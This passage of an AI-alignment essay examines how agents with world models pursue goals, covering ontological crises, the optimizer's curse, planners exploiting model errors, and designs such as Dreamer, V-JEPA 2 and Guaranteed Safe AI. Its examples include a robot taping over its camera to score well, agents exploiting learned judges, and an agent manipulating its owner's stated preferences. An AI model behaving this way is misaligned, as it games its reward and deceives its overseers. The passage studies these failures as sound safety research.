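People go through ontological crises too, and Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a principle for handling them. If something you value turns out to be made of something else, you should by default value what it is made of in the same way. The article imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because they think heat doesn't exist, or they could conclude that they have had heat all along and now know what it consists of.

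Both reactions are stable, because neither someone who has stopped valuing warmth nor someone who values moving particles sees a reason to change. Consistency therefore can't settle the matter. Arbital presents the principle as a claim about what people ought to do and appeals to those who are still undecided. The article argues that it would be silly to demand that the lowest level of physics match the concepts people happen to be born with.

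The default gives a clear answer when the old concept corresponds to one thing in the new ontology, but it is less helpful when the concept splits into several. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, then learned that the two are physically different, they might go on valuing both, or they might come to feel differently about one of them. The robot is in a similar position with its 30 particles. Under the default, it should go on valuing clean rooms, but this doesn't settle what counts as a clean room.

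Another difficulty arises when the old concept was part of a false theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good. After learning the truth, they could look for the closest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Arbital suggests that they go back to their original feeling about warmth and apply it to the new physics instead.

De Blanc's procedure resembles the search for the closest thing to caloric, since it looks for the best match to the old states, however mistaken they were. An artificial agent whose utility function mentions only caloric has no earlier feeling to go back to. Hibbard's design does better, at least in principle, because the designers' specification remains part of the agent. The agent can match that specification directly to the new model instead of translating the old match. A robot that had mistaken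 a taped-over camera for a clean room might then correct the mistake, though the new match can still go wrong in all the ways the first one could.

It is also hard to say which of people's beliefs to keep and which to rewind. Arbital notes that Christian ideas about souls seem to have helped turn people against slavery, so an AI that discarded every moral conviction with a doubtful factual origin might discard some of the best ones. But preserving every explicit moral theory would mean keeping many that are incoherent or evil. The article considers several places to draw the line and leaves the question open.

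### Variables that survive a change of model

Designers could also try to avoid the crisis by basing utility on variables that any good model will contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell show what such a variable has to be like. They call it a natural latent, and define it for two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, by two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the variable, learning about X₁ reveals nothing further about X₂.
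- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it very precisely from either of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. Once you know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the particles in one chunk give you almost no information about those in the other.

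Now suppose another model explains the same gas with different hidden variables. If these variables fully explain the connection between the two chunks, they must contain all the information that the chunks share. That information includes the temperature, since either chunk reveals it, so the new variables must determine the temperature even if none of them resembles it.

No weaker conditions would guarantee translation. Another agent could always use X₁ as its hidden variable, because X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. A variable that is guaranteed to translate must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so the variable must be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

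This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the thermostat goal. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about the two chunks and fully explains their connection, its variables determine the temperature, so the old goal still has meaning. Designers can check for a natural latent while they have only the old model, whereas de Blanc's translation method requires both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to see whether a concept is likely to survive a future theory.

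A coin example illustrates the approximate version of the guarantee. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats this. The two batches usually give the same answer. On average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer remain after seeing the second batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

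The average is this low because few of the possible coins are close to fair. For those few, the uncertainty is close to a full bit, and an agent that could choose its coin might choose one of them.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity that each part determines on its own accounts for everything the parts have in common. The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into parts and on what they predict about those parts. A crisis often begins because the old model made a wrong prediction, so the guarantee covers only the predictions that the new model keeps.

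The theorem also doesn't determine whether the robot should follow the strict rule or the loose rule. Let X₁ and X₂ be the left and right halves of a room. In every past room, both halves had very little dust or both had a lot, so either half was enough to tell whether the room was clean. If the two halves are also independent given whether the room is clean, then "clean or dirty" is a natural latent, and the new model must still contain the distinction. But the theorem applies to the rooms that the two models expect, and the two rules agree on all of those, so under the theorem they are the same variable. The rules disagree about the room with 30 particles that Plan A produces.

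## Can the agent still score well without achieving the outcome?

The robot can score well while the room stays dirty, even if its utility function refers to the right variable in its model and the robot never rewrites the function. The robot scores the rooms that its model predicts, and those predictions can be wrong. If the function depends on what the owner wants, the robot may also be able to score well by changing the owner's mind.

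### A model that is wrong about the tape

Suppose the robot believes that taping the picture over the lens will clean the room with probability 0.9, and that the camera will stay accurate afterwards. It believes that actually cleaning the room will work with probability 0.8, so it tapes the picture over the lens. Its utility function correctly prefers clean rooms, but its model wrongly predicts that taping the picture there will produce one.

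The tape also hides the evidence against this mistake. For comparison, suppose the robot also wrongly thinks that sweeping with a broom that has lost its bristles cleans a room with probability 0.9. In each case, it starts by giving the wrong model a probability of 99% and the right one 1%, and it acts on whichever is more probable, as Hibbard's agent does. When it sweeps with the broom, the camera reads "dirty", and two such readings are enough for it to change models. When it tapes the camera, the reading is always "clean". The right model predicts this with certainty and the wrong one with probability 0.9, so the robot needs 44 readings to change models. If it had believed that taping *always* cleans the room, no number of readings through the tape would have corrected it. It could remove the tape and look, but it thinks the taped camera has already shown it the room.

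Hibbard replied to this sort of worry with the example of a pistol mistaken for a hair dryer, a much simpler failure than wireheading. He is right that any planning agent needs a good model, but simple failures are easy to notice. Designers who see a robot sweeping with a bare stick will correct its model. They are less likely to notice a taped camera, because its log looks like a record of good work. Testing therefore tends to remove the failures Hibbard has in mind and leave the ones that are harder to notice.

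Optimizing against a model can fail even when the model is good overall. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which someone uses a model to choose a treatment, represented by a number between 0 and 1. The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, and its data come from a randomized experiment. Yet the treatment with the highest predicted benefit achieves nothing, and that predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. The model's errors are in regions where data are sparse, so they barely affect its average accuracy, but a search for the best treatment selects one from those regions.

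### Choosing the best-looking plan

When the robot searches through many plans, it tends to overestimate the one it picks, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it compares 100 plans, each truly worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen plan looks worth about 0.75.

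| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best one | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. It also separates two goals a decision-maker may have, knowing what the chosen option is really worth and not missing a better one. The robot in this example doesn't miss a better plan, because all the plans are equally good. But if it could also call a cleaning service for a guaranteed 0.6, it would reject the service for a plan that looks worth 0.75 and get only 0.5.

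The damage is greater if the robot is less certain about the value of its bad plans than its good ones. Suppose it knows that cleaning is worth 0.8. It also considers many odd plans involving the camera, all worth 0, and estimates their values with a standard deviation of 0.2. An odd plan beats cleaning only if its estimate is at least four standard deviations too high, which happens about once in 32,000 plans.

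| Worthless plans considered | Chance that one looks better than cleaning | Average true value of the robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.03 |

So the robot does worse the more plans it considers. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies a choice among boxes with hidden rewards and noisy estimates of known accuracy. It cites a proof that taking the highest estimate isn't the best policy, and a proposal to subtract a multiple of each estimate's standard deviation before choosing. If the robot subtracted one standard deviation, the 96% in the last row would fall to about 3%. But the robot would have to know which of its estimates are unreliable, and the robot that believes in taping doesn't.

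Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so searching harder does no damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which studies the training of language models, finds that the result depends on how accurate the evaluator is among the best outputs. The robot's estimates therefore have to be good for the plans at the top of its list, though they can be poor for plans it would never choose.

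### Planners that exploit their world models

Experiments with learned world models show the same effect. The planners look for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to a goal image. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in whatever direction most improves the prediction. In a simulated maze, the predicted distance to the goal shrank, but the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, showed almost no gap between the predicted and true distances.

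CEM is not safe in general, though. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran it on Wall, a task that requires getting through a door between two rooms, and executed its current plan after every round of search. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted results kept improving. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap in a maze task where Tian and colleagues also saw no loss with CEM.

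Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. On the Wall task, the model's predicted score separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

They traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rates and passed the usual accuracy check, yet it underestimated how far an action changes the position. CEM then found actions that were too large and that the model expected to work. Tian and colleagues compared several remedies:

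| Method on Wall | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Keeping actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalizing plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Checking the actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Correcting the training data | 82% |

For the check in the fifth row, a small separate network infers the total action that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that total. This works because plans that exploit a model error tend to have actions that don't match their predicted states. But the check brought no significant gain in the six combinations that had lost few problems, and success in one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

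A much simpler remedy is to observe the result and plan again. CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check when it stopped each search after 10 rounds, carried out the plan, and then planned once more from where it had ended up. The robot with the tape can't recover this way, because its bad plan also disables the camera that would reveal the failure.

Adding training data from the places a planner visits doesn't always help. Agrawal and colleagues ran their planner's action sequences in the simulator and retrained the world model on the results. This left success on the Wall task at 80%. Training the model on examples altered to cause large prediction errors raised it to 96%.

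### Optimizing against a learned judge

A search can exploit a learned classifier in the same way. Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave it a 0.99 probability of being a tabby cat, though it still looked like coloured blocks. If the robot's utility function used a learned detector for "clean room", a thorough search could find rooms that the detector would classify as clean but no person would.

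Training a language model against a judge is a slower search of this kind. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using a grader that follows a list of criteria. A separate score, used as a stand-in for true quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that Gemma was evading their probes after 360 steps, but that run may be too short to show much.

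Improving the judge helps, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the largest true improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. The study's data run from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the formula held beyond that range, repeating the increase seen across it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the judge on new human feedback also slows the decline, but each round helps less.

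### Turner's objection to evaluating plans

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that search for highly rated plans. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, he has a reason to learn how to fool her. Likewise, an agent that wants its plans to be rated highly for diamond production will look for any plan that gets a high rating, including plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

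Turner distinguishes this from a slightly wrong goal. Two people obsessed with diamonds may prefer different colors, but both will produce diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high ratings may produce none. Current-utility evaluation doesn't help, because the agent leaves the evaluator intact and gives it a plan that it rates too highly.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally capable planner. He makes an exception for functions that reward only one exact series of actions. A planner has nothing to exploit in such a function, but the designers must already know the plan to write it.

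He prefers agents that consider a few plans and whose values guide what they think about next. His follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, argues that such agents will steer away from inputs that fool their own values. For example, a student who values learning has reason to avoid being fooled about it, because they would learn less.

Whether the objection applies to Hibbard's agent depends on what the agent is trying to do. In a discussion of Turner's essay, one reader divided the evaluator into a part that predicts outcomes and a part that scores them. An agent that wants the real outcome to score well will try to correct wrong predictions, while an agent that wants the rating itself will try to exploit them. Hibbard's agent is the first kind, so it would stop taping if it learned that taping doesn't clean rooms. But it still takes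 the plan with the highest expected utility, and a search through enough plans will find overrated ones even if the agent isn't looking for them, so Turner is right about what an exhaustive search will find.

Another reader doubted that the alternative is any safer. The child has to be taught to value hard work, and may instead learn to value difficult tasks, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds will likewise teach an agent to value pictures, and the agent will pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued a high rating.

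Considering only a few plans reduces the optimizer's curse. In the example with plans worth 0.5, the best of three looks worth only 0.58. But this reader argued that it doesn't fully solve the problem either, because if the robot learned to produce plans by getting high scores from the same evaluator, much of the search has already happened. The results on Wall support this concern, since stopping the search at its best round helped less than checking the plans.

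Turner's defender replied that a design with an evaluator works only if the agent cares about the evaluator's verdict and the evaluator withstands everything the agent can think of. An agent that values diamonds directly only needs the right value. The critic answered that both difficulties arise because people can't reliably judge what an AI does, in training or afterwards. He asked for a story in which the evaluator design fails and the other has no matching failure. He also thought an evaluator had the advantage of being able to favour plans that help people decide whether they want diamonds or sapphires, if they don't yet know.

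By the end they agreed that designers might do better to examine why an agent chose a plan than to predict everything the plan would cause, but they still disagreed about which design was more promising. Turner argues well against searching through every possible plan. However, his alternative depends on a reliable way to instil values, and no one in this exchange showed that one exists.

### A utility function that refers to a person

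Dewey's agent solves what Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the utility function and it has to refer to a person's values instead. An agent that wants to satisfy someone could then do so by making that person easier to satisfy.

Suppose the robot is a value learner with two candidate utility functions, one for an owner who wants the room cleaned and one for an owner who wants it left alone. Its rule weighs them by what the owner says at the end of the day. She currently wants the room cleaned, and cleaning it is worth 0.8. But the robot can try to talk her into saying that she likes the room as it is, which works with probability 0.95. That plan is worth 0.95, so the robot persuades her instead of cleaning, without changing the rule. A better rule would detect that the robot had talked her into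 her answer, but then the designers would have to write a rule that detects every kind of undue influence.

This is why Demski doubts that Dewey's uncertainty over utility functions is enough. It isn't obvious how to set up that uncertainty correctly. Demski and Garrabrant describe the successor's task as learning the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". The owner's words also have the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues found in rewards. If she says "well done" whenever the room is clean, the robot may conclude that the goal is to hear those words.

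Demski compares the two problems by asking what a fix would look like. Designers could go on patching a reward learner forever, for instance by punishing each form of tampering they discover. Switching to an observation-utility maximizer makes these patches unnecessary. For the hard problem, he knows of no such switch. Training an agent on examples in which it must leave its reward circuitry alone doesn't teach it to leave people alone. (Turner thinks both problems rest partly on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, because trained agents need not seek reward.)

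One proposal treats the human as the evaluator and has the agent choose actions she would approve of. Demski describes this as trying to turn the hard problem into the easy one. The agent would then judge a plan to change the human's mind by what she thinks of the plan now. But the agent would still be searching for plans that her present judgment rates highly, so Turner's objection applies, especially if the agent can choose among long, persuasive proposals.

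### Easy and hard delusion boxes

Everitt asked Demski whether the delusion box belongs to the easy problem or the hard one, and suspected that it was a different problem. In Everitt's terms, the easy problem corresponds to tampering with the reward function, and the hard problem to tampering with the feedback people give about it. Neither covers tampering with the function's inputs.

Demski replied that the delusion box has an easy and a hard version of its own. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, so a model-based utility function gives the agent no reason to enter, and no credit if it enters by accident and knows that it has. In the hard version, the agent can't have a perfect model of the world, and designers need some guarantee that it will avoid anything that works like a delusion box, including things its model doesn't represent as one.

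Hibbard's examples deal with the easy version of the problem. The robot whose model predicts that taping will clean the room faces the hard version. It has a utility function over the state of the room, as Hibbard recommends, but it still walks into the box because there is no box in its model. Demski offers no solution to the hard version.

### Not knowing what one's own utility function says

An agent can face the hard problem even when its utility function is fixed and complete. The function may be too difficult to compute, so the agent has to estimate its output. Demski calls such an agent logically uncertain about its utility function, meaning that the output follows from information the agent already has, but the agent can't work it out.

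His example is an AI that wants to do whatever an imaginary human society would choose after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate this society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. Suppose it realizes that the imaginary people would work out that they are in a thought experiment and would simulate the real world to inform their decisions. Their simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If that copy could break out and take control of the deliberation, it could make the society choose values that are very easy to satisfy. The copy makes the same decisions as the AI, so the AI can influence the verdict it is supposed to follow.

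The robot could also score well without cleaning if its utility function were defined as what its owner would want after a month of careful thought, during which she consults an exact copy of the robot. If the copy would persuade her in that imagined month that dirty rooms are fine, the robot scores 1 for doing nothing. Current-utility evaluation doesn't rule this out, because the robot keeps the same utility function throughout and only influences what that function returns.

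Demski suggests that the agent ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function, and plan as if it could affect only the real world. The robot would estimate what the owner would want, treat that estimate as given, and then decide whether to clean. The imaginary society could then contain any number of copies of the AI without giving the AI a reason to corrupt the society's verdict. This is better than requiring that the society never simulate the AI, since a design shouldn't depend on what imaginary people happen to do.

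The proposal resembles Armstrong's methods for making an agent indifferent to certain effects of its actions. It also resembles causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action would cause, not what the action reveals about copies of itself. Demski sees a deep connection between these ideas and corrigibility, but warns that the picture is "a little too clean, and likely badly wrong in some respect".

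## Do any AI systems work this way today?

No AI system in wide use chooses its actions as Dewey or Hibbard proposed. The closest are experimental robot planners, which use a learned model to predict the results of their actions and score each prediction with a fixed function. But that function compares a predicted view with a photograph, so it is more like a goal over observations than Hibbard's utility over hidden states. Present systems and proposals differ mainly in what they score:

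| Kind of system | What it scores | How people supply the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer and similar agents | Imagined futures, by predicted reward | Rewards recorded during training |
| Robot planners such as V-JEPA 2 | Predicted internal states, by distance from a goal | A photograph of the desired result |
| Guaranteed Safe AI and related proposals | Plans, by whether an explicit model predicts harm | A written safety requirement |
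| Language-model agents trained by reinforcement | Nothing explicit while they act | Rewards in training, then instructions |

### Agents that predict their reward

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play. Its training has three phases:

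1. The world model learns to predict what will appear on the screen after each mouse and keyboard action.
2. Two small networks learn to predict, from the model's internal state, which actions the recorded players took and which rewards followed.
3. The agent plays in futures that the model generates. The reward network labels each imagined step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total.

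Collecting a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, and Hafner and colleagues say that no earlier agent had done it without playing the real game during training.

The reward network determines what the agent learns to pursue, and its own training target is the reward in the records. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, gives the general form:

$$\hat{R}(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t$$

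Here r_t is the reward the agent received at step t, and R̂ is the learned function that predicts r_t from the state and action. The agent looks for behaviour with the highest total R̂ in its imagined futures. Hibbard's agent also scores the states of a learned model, but its score comes from the designer's description of what matters.

Suppose the robot in the dirty room learns this way. Its records may or may not include days when a picture covered the lens.

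| State in the world model | Correctly bound utility | Reward predictor, records include taping | Reward predictor, records without taping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room clean, camera clear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room dirty, camera clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room dirty, camera taped | 0 | 1 | Could be anything |

A better world model doesn't help here, because it lets the reward predictor recognize a taped camera more reliably and so predict the reward of 1 with more confidence.

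Dreamer 4's reward network stays fixed in the third phase, so one could describe that phase as maximizing a utility function over a world model. Dewey's definition also covers reward maximizers. But a function that imitates received rewards reproduces their errors, even if it is called a utility function. Once training is over, the policy picks each action directly, without comparing imagined futures. Dewey's argument that an agent will refuse to rewrite its utility function depends on the agent evaluating the rewrite before making it, which the trained Dreamer 4 agent doesn't do.

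Dreamer 4 does have one feature that Hibbard's design would also need. The parts of the network that represent the task receive information from the world model but send none back, so the model's predictions depend on the agent's actions and not on its task. Otherwise, after training on recordings of players looking for diamonds, the model might predict that having the task makes diamonds appear. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which uses the Dreamer framework, separates the world model from the task further. During the first stage of training, task rewards can't affect the world model, though they still train a separate reward predictor. The agent's goal can therefore come entirely from reward even when the world model is learned without it.

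### Planners that aim for a photograph

Meta's V-JEPA 2 model needs no reward (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025). The team first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene. It predicts an internal representation of each part, a large array of numbers, instead of the pixels. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how this representation changes when a robot arm moves.

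To set a task, a person gives the planner a photograph of the desired result. The planner then searches for the actions with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(a_1 \ldots a_T) = \lVert P(a_1 \ldots a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

P is the predicted representation after actions a₁ to a_T, starting from arm position s and the current camera image, whose representation is z. The goal photograph's representation is z_g, and the double bars add up the differences between corresponding numbers in the two arrays. The planner carries out only the first action, then makes a new plan from a new camera image.

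Assran and colleagues tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It always succeeded in moving the arm to a position shown in a photograph. The table shows how often the planner and Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded on tasks with objects.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
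|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move the arm while holding it | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

Picking up and placing an object looks easier than grasping one partly because people gave the planner more help. They supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

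*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with larger models, data from 12 kinds of robot and only one goal photograph. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. Success generally rose with model size. π0.5, a model that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place trials but in none of the lifting trials. The models were trained differently, so this comparison is only rough.

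Like Dewey's agent, these planners score predicted futures before acting, and the score doesn't come from a reward channel. But the predicted state is a representation of what the camera will see. If the arm could hold the goal photograph in front of the camera, and the model predicted the resulting view correctly, that plan would score very well. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the planner is a goal-seeking agent with a goal over observations. So far its limited movements and training have prevented this, since each action moves the arm by at most about 13 centimetres and the model learned from videos of ordinary manipulation.

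Someone also has to produce the result once, or something that looks like it, to photograph it. For RoboJEPA, people moved the arm and placed the object by hand to take the picture. This works for a cup on a table but not for John Smith's health.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

Even for a cup, comparing representations is a crude measure of success. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the standard version for a related model, which divides an image into 256 patches and represents each by 1,280 numbers. The cost is the average squared difference across all these numbers. If a cup covers five patches, it accounts for about 2% of the numbers, so a change in the background could easily affect the cost more than the cup does. The paper replaces this average with a learned cost.

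Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a similar failure in a simulated world of two rooms connected by a door. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The world model's predictions stayed useful for at least 75 steps, well beyond the 25 steps the planner looked ahead. The fault was in the score, which was based on the distance between representations. Close to the goal, this distance increased with the real distance, but it levelled off at about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal could improve its score by moving farther away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up farther from the goal than it had started.

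Singh then changed only the score, keeping the same world model and search method. The table shows the results for goals 100 steps away, both for a reproduction of the model and for the version its original developers released.

| Score | Reproduction | Original developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions read from the representations | 88% | 70% |
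| Learned estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal | 98% | 34% |

The step estimate did best on the reproduction because it took the wall into account. For pairs of places the same distance apart, its estimate was 24% higher on average when the two places were in different rooms. It did much worse on the other model, whose predictions drift into unrealistic states where the learned estimate is unreliable.

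This problem differs from the one on Wall, where the planner exploited errors in the model's predictions. Here a simple readout could recover the agent's position from the model almost perfectly, but the score didn't use that information properly. Singh's study covers one toy world and one training run per model, so it can't show how common the fault is. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports similar evidence from a wider set of simulated robot arm tasks. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded on 35.2% of them, and a better predictor raised this to 58.3%. Slot-JEPA, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1%. *Slot-JEPA* concludes that prediction errors alone cannot explain the failures, because V-JEPA 2.1's score also tracked the arm's real distance from the goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's did.

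### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun, one of the developers of V-JEPA 2, has proposed an agent design that is closer to Hibbard's. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that measures the agent's discomfort as a single number. The module's intrinsic cost, which learning can't change, contains built-in drives such as avoiding damage. Its other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. In his slides, LeCun (2022) applies the cost to each state that the world model predicts for a plan, so the agent minimizes a fixed function of modelled states.

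LeCun also requires that nothing outside the agent can modify the intrinsic cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his reason, which is to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. LeCun wants to make changing the function impossible, whereas Dewey wanted the agent to have no motive to change it. LeCun's planner might also have no such motive, because it evaluates plans using its present costs. However, the slides also describe training a fast policy on the results of planning. While that policy is in control, the agent acts without evaluating futures, so Dewey's argument doesn't apply.

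A fixed cost module also has to read a model that keeps learning. Suppose the designers connect the cost for a dirty room to one variable in the robot's model, and further learning spreads that information across several other variables. The module still reads the old variable, which may now represent something else. The agent might not detect this ontological crisis, because the module would still produce a number.

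The essay that quotes LeCun also argues that his proposal doesn't solve the problem of aligning such an agent. Designers still have to write costs that produce good behaviour, and a ban on changing those costs also preserves the designers' mistakes. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that AMI says its systems will be "controllable and safe", but that LeCun gave no date for the first world model. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported on a talk in which he again presented world models as the alternative to large language models.

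### Safety requirements over an explicit model

Other researchers propose that people state safety requirements in terms of a world model that they can read and check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

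Suppose the specification requires the robot to keep the chance of destroying its owner's papers below 1%. According to the model, sweeping everything off the desk has a 30% chance of destroying them, and dusting around them has a 0.5% chance. The verifier rejects the first plan and accepts the second. It would also accept doing nothing, because the specification only limits the risk to the papers, so the robot's reason to clean has to come from somewhere else.

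If people can read the model, they can check that "papers" refers to the right thing, which removes much of the binding problem. But a model that is required to be readable could leave out part of the truth, as Arbital's example of a model made only of atoms shows. If the model omits the papers under the rug, the proof remains valid within the model even though the robot ruins them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, proposed a different use of world models in February 2025. His Scientist AI would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also act as a guardrail for another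 AI, blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit organization, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. Both projects were still at the research stage in mid-2025.

Scientist AI would supply the probabilities P in Dewey's formula and leave out the utility function U. A system that doesn't prefer one future to another has no reason to tape over a camera. However, its answers have to be honest, and training could instead produce a system whose answers match what people would conclude, like the human simulator in the Alignment Research Center's report.

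### Does reward become a trained agent's goal?

Most of today's AI agents are language models. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. When the agent is in use, it normally receives no reward and has no explicit utility function. Any goals it has depend on how training shaped the network.

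Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that such agents will not, by default, have reward as their main goal. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the robot gets a reward after each room it cleans, training may strengthen a concern for clean rooms or just a habit of picking things up. Training strengthens a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward were already guiding the robot's actions. A robot that already cares about clean rooms might also avoid taping the camera because it foresees that doing so would lead training to change its values.

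In a discussion under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter suggested that an AI would reject wireheading if it judged its plans by its current value function. Another replied that existing reinforcement learning algorithms already judge plans this way, and that the result depends on what the value function contains. That is right about a single decision, but later rewards also change the value function. Suppose the robot values cleaning at 0.8 and taping at 0. Each time it tapes, its estimate for taping moves a tenth of the way towards the reward of 1. After 16 tries the estimate is 0.81, and the robot prefers taping. If it tapes only by chance, about once in 100 days, this takes around 1,600 days. An agent that rarely explores may therefore keep its old preference for a long time, as Turner expects, but each try makes taping more attractive.

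Abram Demski replied to Turner that training can't penalize a policy for tracking the process that produces the reward. Suppose the robot's owner rewards it for each room that looks clean, but never checks under the bed. A robot that cares about clean rooms also cleans under the bed and finishes nine rooms a day. A robot that tracks what the owner rewards skips the bed and finishes ten. Training favours the second robot by one reward a day, and no reward the owner gives will count against its way of choosing, because if she starts checking under the bed, it will start cleaning there.

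The two claims are compatible because Turner describes what training is likely to produce, while Demski describes what training can't remove once it exists. A policy that tracks the reward process has to appear before training can favour it, and a simple agent may never form the idea of a grader. A language model is trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and rewards, so Demski's point seems more worrying for language models than for a cleaning robot. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an idealized agent, since no observation can refute its hypothesis that the goal was for the reward itself to be sent.

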